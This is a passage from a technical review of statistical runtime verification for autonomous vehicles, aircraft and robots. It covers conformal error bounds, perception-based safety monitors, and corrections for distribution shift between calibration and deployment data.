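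Some limits come from physics, such as the grip of tyres on a dry road. Others come from recordings. Koschi and colleagues took the 0.6 m/s² limit for pedestrians from labelled video. Suppose engineers record the highest acceleration of each of 999 pedestrians and use the largest value as the limit. The next pedestrian from the same pool exceeds it with probability at most one in a thousand, by the rank argument of conformal prediction. Such a limit has a failure probability even if nobody states it, and it depends on the recordings in the same way as a calibrated error bound. In the tests of Chakraborty and colleagues, about one recorded trajectory in 200 left even the worst-case set.

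## Forecasting safety when the state is seen only through sensors

The F-16 verifier receives the aircraft's altitude as a number, but many robots can't directly measure the quantities in their safety requirements. For example, a car may be required to stay at least 2 metres from every pedestrian, while its computer receives camera images, which contain no distances. The verifier then has to estimate the current state from the sensor data as well as predict future states, and both steps add errors.

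### Two errors and one failure probability

Suppose that software estimates the distance to a pedestrian from camera images, and a predictor forecasts that distance for the next two seconds. For each calibration drive, the engineers compare three values of the smallest distance during those two seconds: the forecast, the value that the camera software later estimates, and the true value from a simulator or an instrumented test track. The total error splits exactly into two parts:

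forecast − true value = (forecast − later estimate) + (later estimate − true value)

The first bracket is the forecast error and the second is the estimation error. As in the direct method, only positive errors are dangerous.

To keep the total failure probability at 5%, the engineers can split it equally and calibrate each bound at 2.5%. If those bounds are 1 metre for the forecast error and 0.5 metres for the estimation error, the verifier has to subtract 1.5 metres from the forecast. The drive passes with a forecast of 3.8 metres, which leaves at least 2.3 metres, but not with a forecast of 3.2 metres, which leaves only 1.7.

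The engineers can also treat the camera software and the predictor as one predictor and calibrate the total error directly. They don't have to divide the failure probability between the two, and the bound is usually smaller because the worst errors of both kinds seldom coincide. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the 5% bound on their sum is 0.94 metres instead of 1.5, so the forecast of 3.2 metres passes.

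Separate bounds are more practical when the predictor changes often. Engineers can measure the forecast error by comparing forecasts with the camera software's own later estimates, without ground truth, so they can calibrate a new predictor on ordinary drives and keep the 0.5-metre bound.

In both cases, the predictor must receive estimated positions during calibration, as it will on the road. Calibrating with true positions would underestimate the prediction errors on the road, because extrapolation magnifies errors in the sensor readings, as it does in straight-line altitude forecasts.

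### Reconstructing the state or skipping it

A monitor can also predict directly from sensor readings whether a system will become unsafe. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) compared this approach on six simulated systems with a two-step design, in which one network reconstructs the recent states from noisy readings and a second predicts safety from those states. One test system was a helicopter model with 28 state variables, of which the monitor received only a noisy measurement of altitude.

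The two-step design was usually slightly more accurate than the direct network. It was right in 98.4% of cases for a pendulum on a cart, compared with 96.3%, but the two tied on a system of water tanks. Cairoli and colleagues attribute the advantage to the true states, which only the two-step design uses in training.

The second network had been trained on true states, so the reconstructed states differed from its training data. Both networks were therefore trained together for a while to adapt the second to the first one's errors. Calibrating them as a combination also avoided dividing the failure probability between them. With a target of 95%, coverage for the helicopter was 94.5% for the reconstructed states, 94.7% for verdicts based on true states, and 95.0% for the two steps together.

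### The chance of safety, forecast from images

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use only recent images and control commands to forecast the probability that a robot will be safe a given number of steps ahead. They tested their forecasts on a simulated racing car that must stay on the track, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that must keep to its lane.

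Some of their predictors were single networks that go directly from images to a safety forecast. Others first compress each image into a short list of numbers, forecast future lists and then judge whether these look safe. For the racing car, the best predictor of the second kind clearly missed fewer unsafe outcomes than a single convolutional network:

| Unsafe outcomes predicted to be safe | 60 steps ahead | 120 steps | 180 steps |
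|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 27% | 39% | 54% |
| Forecast, then judge | 18% | 27% | 36% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that separating the two tasks works better over long horizons. Their results for the physical car give little support for this, since the same two predictors missed 43% and 42% of unsafe outcomes at the longest horizon.

The judging network can also fail on forecast images because they look different from real ones. For the racing car, a network trained on real images misclassified 0.4% of unsafe real images as safe. On 500 forecast images chosen for their strong distortions, this rate rose to 53%. Adjusting the network to each new image, so that its outputs agreed across several altered copies, reduced the rate to 7%.

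Because the yes-or-no forecasts were so unreliable, Mao and colleagues recommend forecasting a probability instead. They first use recorded cases to correct the network's probabilities. For the single network at 180 steps, this correction cut the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of safe outcomes from 14 percentage points to 1.

They then bound the remaining gap between predicted and actual safety rates. They sort recorded cases into groups, draw many random samples from each group, and compare each sample's average prediction with the share of its cases that turned out safe. Conformal prediction turns these differences into one bound per group. The bounds averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the pole and 6 for the physical car. On test data, the bounds held in 96% to 99% of cases, against a target of 95%.

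This guarantee applies to group averages. Suppose the forecast is a 90% chance of staying on the track, with an error bound of 9 points, and the group includes both straight stretches, where the car always stays on the track, and sharp bends, where it stays on only 60% of the time. If a quarter of the cases are bends, the average is exactly 90%, but a car approaching a bend has a 40% chance of leaving the track. The bound also treats the recorded group as fixed, so it doesn't account for the chance that the recordings were unrepresentative.

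The forecast covers only the state at the end of the horizon, so a racing car that leaves the track after 50 steps and is back on it at step 60, when the horizon ends, counts as safe. For an "always" requirement, engineers would have to label each case by whether the system stayed safe throughout the interval and train the predictor on those labels.

### Safety quantities that serve many formulas

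In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate quantities that a program can use to score many formulas, so that the network doesn't need retraining for each new requirement.

The network estimates the smallest and largest values of each of seven basic margins, such as the clearance in front of the robot, over five time windows of up to 16 steps, for a total of 70 numbers. The smallest value is the score of "always" for that margin and window, and the largest is the score of "eventually". As in the indirect method, lower limits on the 70 numbers give a lower limit on the score of every formula that combines them with "and" and "or". Hoxha and colleagues prove that no smaller set of quantities is enough for all these formulas, if a formula's score must never fall when a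 quantity rises and never change by more than the largest change in any quantity.

Their alternative is a network that estimates only the seven current margins, which a program stores and uses to compute the windows. The current margins are easier to learn, and the method works for more formulas, but the error bound has to cover the worst error at any step in the window.

They tested both designs on a simulated robot crossing the path of three pedestrians and on recorded Waymo traffic, using small overhead images. There were 1,000 calibration runs for the robot and 1,066 for the traffic, with a failure probability of 10%. The requirement in this table is that the front clearance was always sufficient, which was true at practically every moment:

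| Test and window | Error bound, windows estimated | Error bound, current margins estimated | Confirmed, windows | Confirmed, current margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 1 step | 0.33 | 0.21 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Robot, 16 steps | 0.56 | 2.25 | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Waymo, 1 step | 0.81 | 0.91 | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Waymo, 16 steps | 1.91 | 2.94 | 85.5% | 74.4% |

These bounds apply only to this formula and to one random moment per run. Most bounds for a whole run are much larger. Hoxha and colleagues store the calibration errors, so they can recompute the bound for each new formula without new data. A single bound that covers all formulas at once would be at least as large.

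Here too, a monitor can have high coverage and still miss many violations. One Waymo requirement held at 96% of moments. The network that estimates windows confirmed it at 85% of all moments, and 98.5% of these confirmations were correct. But the wrong confirmations occurred at 32% of the moments when the requirement was violated.

All the windows lie in the past, so this monitor estimates but does not forecast. The engineers could train the same network to predict the smallest clearance over the next 16 steps, because the recordings contain that too, but Hoxha and colleagues did not try this. The argument for the lower limits would still apply, though the errors would probably be larger.

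### Requirements written with reference images

Some requirements, such as that a robot is holding an object, have no obvious measurement, and checking them would normally take a special detector. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference image instead. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. A predicate is true if the current embedding is close enough to that of the reference image. The temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until" apply to these predicates as usual.

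In one example, the reference image shows an object that the robot has not grasped. Four consecutive images are at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from it. With a threshold of 0.409, "always not grasped" scores −0.018 because the last distance exceeds the threshold by 0.018. The last image does show the robot holding the object.

The threshold determines what counts as similar. To calibrate it, Kapoor and colleagues take, for each recorded run, the largest distance among the images in which the predicate is actually true. They then rank these distances and choose the threshold as in conformal prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, this threshold detects every true instance in a new run.

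This protects against missed violations only if the predicate describes something bad. If the requirement is "never close to the obstacle", the engineer wants to detect every approach. If it is "always holding the object", a high threshold makes the monitor accept images in which the robot has dropped the object. In that case, the engineer has to calibrate on images in which the predicate is false and set the threshold below most of their distances.

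In a simulated navigation task with 100 runs, the monitor detected 93% of arrivals at a goal when calibrated at a failure probability of 10%, and 83% when it used a threshold chosen for the best overall accuracy. Calibration lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. The monitor recognised the order of the work phases in four of five recordings of a real robot arm. It failed on the fifth, where the phases had similar embeddings.

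This monitor evaluates images that the camera has already taken. To predict safety, it would need forecast embeddings and a threshold calibrated on them, since an evaluator trained on real images can be wrong about forecast ones. A single image also doesn't show speed, so checking a speed limit requires an embedding that includes earlier images.

### Hidden states with uncertain probabilities

A hidden Markov model describes a system by states that nobody observes directly, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. From a series of readings, a monitor can calculate how likely the system is to be in each state and how likely a violation is from that state.

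Suppose a vehicle beside a runway will cross it in 10% of landings. A camera reports movement in 80% of these cases and in 10% of the others. After one report of movement, the probability that the vehicle will cross is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%.

The initial 10% comes from recordings and may be wrong. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a range for each probability, and their monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. If the initial probability could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the probability of a crossing is between 30% and 67%, and the monitor reports 67%.

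If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor would calculate from those probabilities and the same sensor readings. But Skurka and colleagues prove only that the ranges converge to the true values as the data grow without limit, so after a finite number of runs a range may still exclude the true value.

In a simulation of two robots that must not collide, a model with a single learned value for each probability underestimated the risk for almost half of the sensor records, while a model with a range for each almost never did. The results were worse when the researchers left out some of the variables that determine the state, and the proof of convergence no longer applies in that case. On the largest models of an airport, with more than 10,000 states, no learned monitor came close to the ideal one. On a model with 2,161 states,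 a check took 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 milliseconds with single probabilities.

### Ground truth and replaceable parts

All these methods need something during development that the deployed system doesn't have:

| Method | Ground truth needed | If the predictor or encoder changes | If the requirement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the state, then forecast | true states in the calibration runs | new forecast bound | new bounds |
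| Mao and colleagues | safe or unsafe, at the forecast step | new calibration | new labels, retraining and calibration |
| Hoxha and colleagues | true margins at every step | retraining of the output layers, new calibration | new bound from stored errors, if the 70 quantities suffice |
| Kapoor and colleagues | a label for every image and predicate | new distances and thresholds | new reference image and labels for a new predicate |
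| Skurka and colleagues | complete sequences of true states | not replaceable, because the model is the predictor | new risk calculation, if the states contain the necessary variables |

Estimating the state first is closest to the black-box verifier of Lindemann and colleagues, because it works with any tracker and any trajectory predictor. Yes-or-no labels are easier to collect than true states, but labelling over 10,000 images for the small physical car still took 5 to 10 hours.

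### A pedestrian the system never detected

If the camera software never detects a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from both the forecast and the later estimate used to check it. The two agree, so the forecast error is zero, and only independent ground truth can reveal the mistake.

Suppose the engineers have such ground truth for 1,000 calibration drives, and in 20 of them the car comes within a metre of a pedestrian it never detected. In each of those 20, the nearest detected person is 30 metres away, so the error is about 29 metres. With a failure probability of 5%, the bound is the 951st smallest error, which leaves out the 49 largest, so the 20 misses hardly change it. The guarantee is still correct on average, but all 20 drives pass because no one was detected nearby. With 60 misses, the bound would jump to about 29 metres and almost no drive would pass.

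Even this check does not work if the ground truth comes from the same sensors. In the Waymo test, the overhead images and the true margins came from the same dataset, so a road user missing from the recordings was missing from both.

A second monitor that doesn't rely on the list of detected objects can catch some of these cases. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew the planned path onto the front camera image and used a vision-language model to judge whether the car would collide within 2.5 seconds. In simulated scenes, one such model by itself flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe images. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal values and calibrated it separately for safe and unsafe cases, giving more weight to similar scenes, which raised the figure to 89.6%, close to the 90%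 target.

The improved monitor also raised an alarm on 51.8% of the safe images, so about three in four alarms were false. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to this result because successive images from one drive resemble each other and the test scenes differed from the calibration scenes. The method doesn't depend on the planner, but it needs access to the vision-language model's internals and can't detect a pedestrian behind a parked van.

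A verifier can assume that somebody is in any area hidden from the sensors. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, 3 metres from the car's path, and walks towards it at 2 metres a second, they reach it after 1.5 seconds. The verifier then accepts a plan only if the car will have passed or stopped by that time. This assumption doesn't help when the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in plain view. Other dangers, such as Mao and colleagues' example of stress inside an aircraft's structure, don't appear in the images at all.

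Verification can still show that, if the sensors have detected everyone who matters, the car will keep its distance with the stated probability. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends attaching such conditions to every safety conclusion and monitoring whether they still hold during operation. Some are easy to check, such as whether the latest image is recent enough. Checking whether the camera software has missed somebody is much harder, because it requires evidence from another sensor or a different detector.

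## Keeping the guarantee when deployment differs from the calibration data

Every calibrated bound depends on the new run coming from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Engineers often can't arrange this because dangerous situations are rare and costly to record. They calibrate in a simulator instead, and the car then encounters wet roads and drivers that the simulator didn't include. This difference is called a distribution shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a system can also cause a shift itself, for instance when robots update their own safety margins.

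### How a shift breaks the rank argument

Suppose the 99 calibration flights, which gave a bound of 22 metres at a failure probability of 5%, all took place in a simulator. The rank argument relies on a new flight's error being equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. But if real gusts add 5 metres to every error, a real flight's error tends to rank higher. It stays within 22 metres only if the same flight would have had an error of at most 17 metres in the simulator. If 90 of the 99 simulated errors are that small, the bound holds for about 90% of real flights instead of 95%.

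The loss can be much larger. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) studies a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a single image. The network was calibrated on computer-generated images and tested on photographs of a model satellite under two kinds of lighting. It estimates the current state instead of forecasting future ones, but its bound relies on the same rank argument.

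| Coverage target | Photographs in diffuse light | Photographs in direct light |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The shift would have looked harmless in a test at the 95% target alone. At the 90% target, the method returned a plausible but wrong set of positions for 18.1% of the photographs in direct light. For another 15.9%, it returned an empty set, which at least shows that something is wrong.

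### A bound that allows for a limited shift

Engineers can keep the guarantee if they know a limit on how much the deployment distribution differs from the calibration distribution. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) developed the general method, robust conformal prediction. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applied it to predicted trajectories.

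The simplest measure of a shift is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For probability densities p and q, it equals half the area between them:

total variation = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Let ε be an upper limit on this distance between the simulator and deployment distributions. If ε is 2% and an error above 22 metres has a probability of 5% in the simulator, its probability in deployment is at most 7%.

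To keep the total at δ, the engineers therefore calibrate with a failure probability of δ − ε. Under calibration conditions, a new error exceeds the resulting bound with a probability of at most δ − ε, and the shift can add at most ε. The rank becomes

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

In an F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 calibration flights, a failure probability of 20% and an ε of 0.142. The rank is ⌈2,001 × 0.942⌉ = 1,885, compared with 1,601 without the correction, so the verifier uses roughly the 94.2% quantile of the errors instead of the 80% quantile. For other measures of distance, finding the rank requires solving a small optimisation problem.

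For the 99 flights and a failure probability of 5%, the correction has this effect:

| Limit on the shift, ε | 0 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank p | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Bound C (m) | 22 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 60 | infinite |

Once the shift ε reaches δ, no number of calibration flights gives a finite bound. If both are 5%, one deployed flight in twenty can be of a kind that never occurred in calibration, with an error of any size. When ε is below δ, a finite bound requires at least (1 − δ + ε)/(δ − ε) calibration flights. With δ at 5%, that is 99 flights for an ε of 4% and 999 for an ε of 4.9%.

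The indirect method can tolerate even less shift if it divides δ among the future steps, because ε then has to be smaller than δ/H. With 200 steps and a failure probability of 5%, ε has to be below 0.025%. Giving each run a single score for all its steps avoids the need to divide δ.

### From trajectories to scores

The bound concerns prediction errors, but engineers may find it more natural to limit the shift in the trajectories themselves. A limit of ε on that shift also applies to the errors. For a fixed predictor and formula, the error exceeds 22 metres on a certain set of trajectories. The probability of that set changes by at most ε, so the probability of an error that large does too. This holds for every predictor and requirement, so the limit remains valid when an engineer replaces the LSTM with a transformer.

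However, this limit can be too large to be useful. Zhao and colleagues created the shift in their F-16 example by taking one simulated flight and adding independent random noise to the altitude at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. The total variation distance is only about 0.07 for a single altitude, but the differences accumulate to about 0.74 over the 106 altitudes in the requirement, far above the failure probability of 0.2.

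Zhao and colleagues got the much smaller 0.142 by comparing the errors instead of the trajectories. That value applies to one predictor and one set of error definitions, so anyone who replaces the predictor has to estimate it again. The largest estimate in the swarm study's comparison of three predictors was 0.217.

### Tests with artificial shifts

The two studies tested the correction in simulations, always with a failure probability of 20% in these cases:

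| Test | Change in deployment | ε, direct method | Rank without correction | Rank with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, minimum altitude | more noise | 0.142 | 1,601 of 2,000 | 1,885 |
| Robot arm | box starts 1 cm further along two axes | 0.051 | 1,201 of 1,500 | 1,278 |
| One drone in a swarm of five | reference speed 5.9 instead of 6 | 0.172 | 401 of 500 | 487 |
| Communication in the same swarm | reference speed 5.9 instead of 6 | 0.140 | 401 of 500 | 471 |

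The robot arm had to carry a box to a target, show it to a human inspector on the way and move it slowly near that person. An LSTM forecast the last 516 steps. The single drone had to avoid the ground and the obstacles and reach the goal.

Each test consisted of 50 repetitions, each with newly drawn calibration runs and 100 or 200 test runs. The papers plot the coverage of each repetition but don't state averages. For the F-16, only the corrected direct method reached the 80% target. In the swarm tests, the corrected coverage for the single drone was centred above 80%, while the uncorrected coverage for the communication requirement fell below 80%. For the robot arm, ε was 0.051, so the uncorrected bound could lose at most about 5 percentage points of coverage.

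The indirect methods exceeded 80% in all these tests. For the F-16, they reached the target even without the correction because their bounds were already conservative enough to cover the shift. This extra margin is not guaranteed to be enough for a different shift.

Every ε in the table is above 0.05, so none of these tests would have had a finite bound at the 5% failure probability used in the original F-16 and car experiments. These shifts were also mild compared with the move from generated images to photographs. In the spacecraft test, coverage in direct light fell about 69 percentage points below the 80% target, so the total variation distance must have been at least about 0.69.

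Yet the uncorrected bound for the 95% target covered 96.8% of those photographs. A correction based on total variation allows for the worst shift of a given size, but a real shift may have far less effect on the part of the distribution that determines the bound.

### Where ε comes from

The main objection to the method is that someone has to supply ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 deployed runs for the F-16, 800 for the robot arm and 500 for the swarm. Engineers who have 800 deployed runs with known outcomes don't need ε, because they can calibrate on those runs directly and get the ordinary guarantee, even at a failure probability of 0.2%.

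The estimate of ε is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing two smoothed histograms, and the guarantee doesn't account for that uncertainty. In the robot-arm and swarm tests, the runs used to estimate ε came from the same set as the runs used to measure coverage. The tests therefore support the formula for a suitable ε, but they don't show that an engineer could have chosen that ε in advance. The size of the physical change is a poor guide to ε. The same small reduction in speed gave an ε of 0.140 for five drones, 0.077 for seven and 0.145 for ten.

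Zhao and colleagues reply that they estimated ε only to validate the method. In practice, they treat it as a setting that makes the verifier more robust, much as engineers in robust control design a controller to tolerate a chosen amount of modelling error. This is reasonable design practice, but the operator can then conclude only that the 95% guarantee holds if the shift is no larger than the chosen ε.

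A verifier can make this condition visible by reporting the largest shift, ε, at which a flight would still pass. With the 99 calibration flights, a predicted score of 30 metres passes for ε up to 1%, a score of 45 metres for ε up to 3%, and a score of 65 metres for ε up to 4%. The first confirmation therefore depends on the simulator matching reality almost perfectly.

Sometimes engineers can calculate ε without any deployed runs. In the robot-arm test, the box started at a random point in a square with 20-centimetre sides, and the shift moved this square by 1 centimetre in both directions. The old and new squares overlap in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of their area, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is 9.75%. If the robot behaves the same way from any given starting position, the trajectories and the errors can't differ by more than that. The estimates from deployed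 runs, 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect ones, are both below this limit. (The calculation ignores the fact that Zhao and colleagues left out runs with failed grasps, whose number may also change.)

This works only if the engineers know everything that has changed and if the old and new conditions overlap. The swarm's reference speed was exactly 6 in calibration and exactly 5.9 in deployment, with no overlap, so the same calculation gives an ε of 1.

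Another approach is to learn from earlier shifts. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating how far future data are likely to shift and choosing the level of protection accordingly. An operator could, for example, compare the errors recorded in different seasons or cities. The estimate assumes that the next shift will be no worse than the earlier ones.

### Small changes in every run

For a swarm that flies slightly more slowly than in the calibration data, it may be more sensible to measure how far the errors move than how many runs change. If each deployed run can be paired with a calibration run whose error differs by at most r, the bound C + r keeps the original failure probability. For example, if C is 22 metres and r is 6 metres, the new bound is 28 metres. The new bound is finite for any δ for which C is finite.

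This measure has the opposite weakness to total variation. A large sensor error in one flight in a million barely affects the total variation distance but makes r very large. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines the two measures by allowing a small share of runs to change arbitrarily and the rest to move by a limited amount. If 1% of flights may change arbitrarily and the rest by up to 6 metres, the bound is 25 + 6 = 31 metres.

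*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of this kind to plan a vehicle's path. It keeps r small by generating calibration data for the current conditions. The researchers train a diffusion model, a neural network that produces random samples, to generate the prediction errors typical of a given value of an observable quantity, such as traffic density. During operation, the system measures this quantity, generates matching errors, calculates C from them and adds a correction for the remaining difference.

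They simulated a vehicle passing two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. They created ten environments with increasingly different destinations for the obstacles, trained the generator on five and tested it on all ten, with a coverage target of 90%. When the vehicle followed its first plan to the end, a bound from a single fixed environment led to frequent collisions. Using generated errors without the correction still led to some collisions. With the correction, coverage reached 90% in all ten environments, and collisions were very rare.

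The five new environments lay between or next to those in the training data, so the generator seldom had to extrapolate. Rahaman and colleagues also state that nobody can know r without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few deployed runs or, for new conditions, from data recorded in the most similar known conditions. Speed is also a problem, because planning with 500 to 1,000 generated samples took less than half a second, which they consider fast enough, but the simulated vehicle's time step is an eighth of a second.

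If engineers replace the predictor, a model that generates prediction errors has to learn the new predictor's errors. Rahaman and colleagues also describe a slower version that generates whole trajectories, on which engineers can run any predictor.

### Making simulated images look real

Chenni and colleagues changed their calibration images instead. They used a translation network to give each computer-generated image the textures and lighting of a photograph, while keeping the satellite in the same place in the image. The known position and orientation therefore remained correct, and nobody had to measure them in real photographs.

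At the 90% target, coverage rose to between 92.4% and 93.6%, depending on the lighting and the translation network. The share of photographs with a plausible but wrong result fell to about 3%. However, the regions became much larger. In two example photographs, the typical radius of the region around a point on the satellite grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

The translation networks had trained on the test photographs, although without the satellite's true positions. Such photographs may not exist before a space mission. Chenni and colleagues also explain that their result is not a guarantee, because coverage can still fall by the total variation distance between the error distributions on translated and real images. Measuring that distance requires photographs with known positions.

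### Weighting the calibration runs

If the same situations occur in calibration and deployment but in different proportions, engineers can give more weight to the situations that have become more common. The correct weight is the likelihood ratio, a situation's probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration.

Suppose 10% of the 99 calibration flights met turbulence, compared with 30% of deployed flights. Each turbulent flight gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each calm one 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. If the four errors above 22 metres all occurred in turbulence, they account for about 12% of the total weight, so a bound of 22 metres would hold for only about 88% of deployed flights. The weighted method raises the bound until at most 5% of the weight lies above it. It counts the new flight's weight as above the bound because that flight's error is unknown. The bound becomes 38 metres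 for a new flight in calm air and 60 metres for one in turbulence.

With exact weights, the original guarantee holds however much the proportions change. But the method relies on two strong assumptions. First, every situation in deployment must also be possible in calibration. If icy roads could never appear in the calibration data, for example, weighting cannot account for them. Second, the future must depend on the observed part in the same way as before. If drivers in a new city brake harder from the same position and speed, weighting by position and speed does not correct for the change.

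*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights robustness scores in this way for a different task, learning STL formulas that classify complete trajectories. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that the second assumption is natural there because a complete trajectory and a formula determine whether the requirement holds. A runtime verifier has only the part of the trajectory observed so far, so that argument doesn't apply to it.

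The weights are also hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues describe each trajectory by a short list of numbers and measure how far it is from its nearest neighbours in the training and deployment data. The weight is the ratio of these distances, raised to the power of the length of the list. If the list has ten numbers, a 10% error in the ratio changes the weight by a factor of 2.6. They therefore clip very large and very small weights, which makes the calculation more stable but the guarantee only approximate.

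### Adjusting the failure probability during operation

A system that learns the true outcome soon after each check can correct itself. After two seconds, the aircraft's verifier knows whether the error exceeded the bound. If it did, the verifier lowers the failure probability that it uses for the next bound, which makes that bound larger. If it didn't, the verifier raises the failure probability slightly:

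next δ = current δ + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the current δ adjusts. With a target of 5% and a γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the current δ by 0.475 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.025, so 19 successes offset one miss.

This rule needs no assumption about the data, not even a limit on the size of the shift. With these settings, the share of misses over T checks differs from the target by at most about 191/T, so it takes around 19,000 checks to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point.

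The guarantee covers only the average over time, so misses may cluster in the first minutes after a change or in the manoeuvres where safety matters most. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods because a good average doesn't ensure safety at each moment. The rule suits errors from which the system can recover, but not a wrong confirmation that lets an aircraft hit the ground, because there are no later checks to offset that error.

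### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A verifier can withhold its verdict when the current run looks unlike the calibration runs, instead of correcting the bound. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, computes an anomaly score throughout each run and takes its maximum. It then sets the alarm threshold using conformal prediction on normal runs.

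As in *SAFE*, this limits false alarms but not misses, and the limit holds only while the calibration data stay representative. According to the study, the thresholds may become wrong if the environment or the operators' behaviour changes, the hardware wears or the sensors drift. It recommends recalibrating them during long deployments.

If a detector decides which flights reach the verifier, the engineers should also run it on the calibration flights and calibrate only on those it accepts, because accepted flights may differ from the rest. The detector still can't detect a shift that leaves the observed part of the flight unchanged. For example, an aircraft with a worn actuator may look normal in level flight and respond too slowly only when it has to pull up.

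| Method | What it assumes | What it needs from deployment | What the guarantee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rank | the shift is at most ε, and ε is below δ | a value for ε | all force if the real shift is larger than ε |
| Generated or translated calibration data | the new errors resemble the real ones | a measured condition or unlabelled images | formal validity, unless a limit on the remaining difference is known |
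| Weighting | only the proportions of situations change | observed parts of deployed runs | exactness, because the weights are estimates |
| Adjusting δ | nothing about the data | the true outcome of every check | any promise about a single check |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | familiar inputs lead to familiar errors | nothing | any limit on errors in the runs it accepts |

A shift that doesn't show in the inputs eventually shows in the prediction errors. With a large calibration set and a failure probability of 5%, about 5 of 100 independent deployed flights should exceed the error bound if conditions haven't changed. The chance of 12 or more doing so is below 1%, so a count that high is strong evidence of a shift. The same 100 flights can then serve as new calibration data. Engineers can collect them while a pilot flies and the verifier runs in the background, before anyone relies on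 its verdicts.

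## Checking again at every step and acting on the result

Once a pilot or a computer relies on the verdicts, the verifier has to repeat its check throughout the flight or drive. A calibrated bound with a failure probability of 5% covers only one check, such as the F-16's at step 230. A car that checks ten times a second makes 600 checks a minute, so if each bound has a 5% chance of failing, an average of 30 fail every minute.

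These failures may come in clusters. Two forecasts made a tenth of a second apart use nearly the same data, so if one is badly wrong, the next probably is too. The guarantee for single checks is consistent both with all 600 bounds failing in one minute out of twenty and with 30 failing in every minute. The probability of at least one failure in a given minute is 5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

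To keep the probability of a failure during the whole minute to at most 5%, the engineers could divide that 5% equally among the 600 checks, just as the basic indirect method divides its failure probability among future steps. They would then need at least 11,999 calibration runs.

### One score for the whole drive

The engineers can avoid the division by using a single score, as with future steps. They run all 600 checks on each recorded minute and use the largest error as that minute's score, so 19 calibration runs are again enough.

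The drawback is a larger bound, because it has to cover the worst moment of nearly every run. Hoxha and colleagues also calculated whole-run bounds for their image-based monitors. For sufficient front clearance over 16 steps, they compare with the random-moment bounds as follows:

| Test | What the network estimates | Bound, random moment | Bound, whole run | Confirmed, random moment | Confirmed, whole run |
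|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | windows | 0.56 | 5.61 | 87.4% | 36.5% |
| Robot | current margins | 2.25 | 6.67 | 60.0% | 36.2% |
| Waymo | windows | 1.91 | 8.78 | 85.5% | 40.7% |
| Waymo | current margins | 2.94 | 4.27 | 74.4% | 65.5% |

On the Waymo traffic, the network that estimates current margins is worse for a random moment but better for a whole run. Its whole-run bound is 4.27 for both short and long windows, because the largest error of the run is already taken over every step that a window could contain.

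The increase can be much smaller. In *Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a score that covers only the first forecast of a run with one that also covers the forecasts made at every later step. Covering all the forecasts enlarged the first forecast's regions by only 20% in a heating simulation and 14% in a robot simulation. One likely reason is that the method scales each error by the typical error size for that forecast time and future step.

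The guarantee covers only as much time as one calibration run. If each run lasts one minute, ten hours of driving contain 600 runs, and at a 5% failure rate the bound fails at least once in an average of 30 of them.

### Calibrating at random moments

Hoxha and colleagues get their smaller bounds by picking one random moment in each calibration run and ranking the errors at those moments. The resulting bound holds at a random moment of a new run. It helps estimate what share of all checks will fail, but it still allows the same 30 failures a minute.

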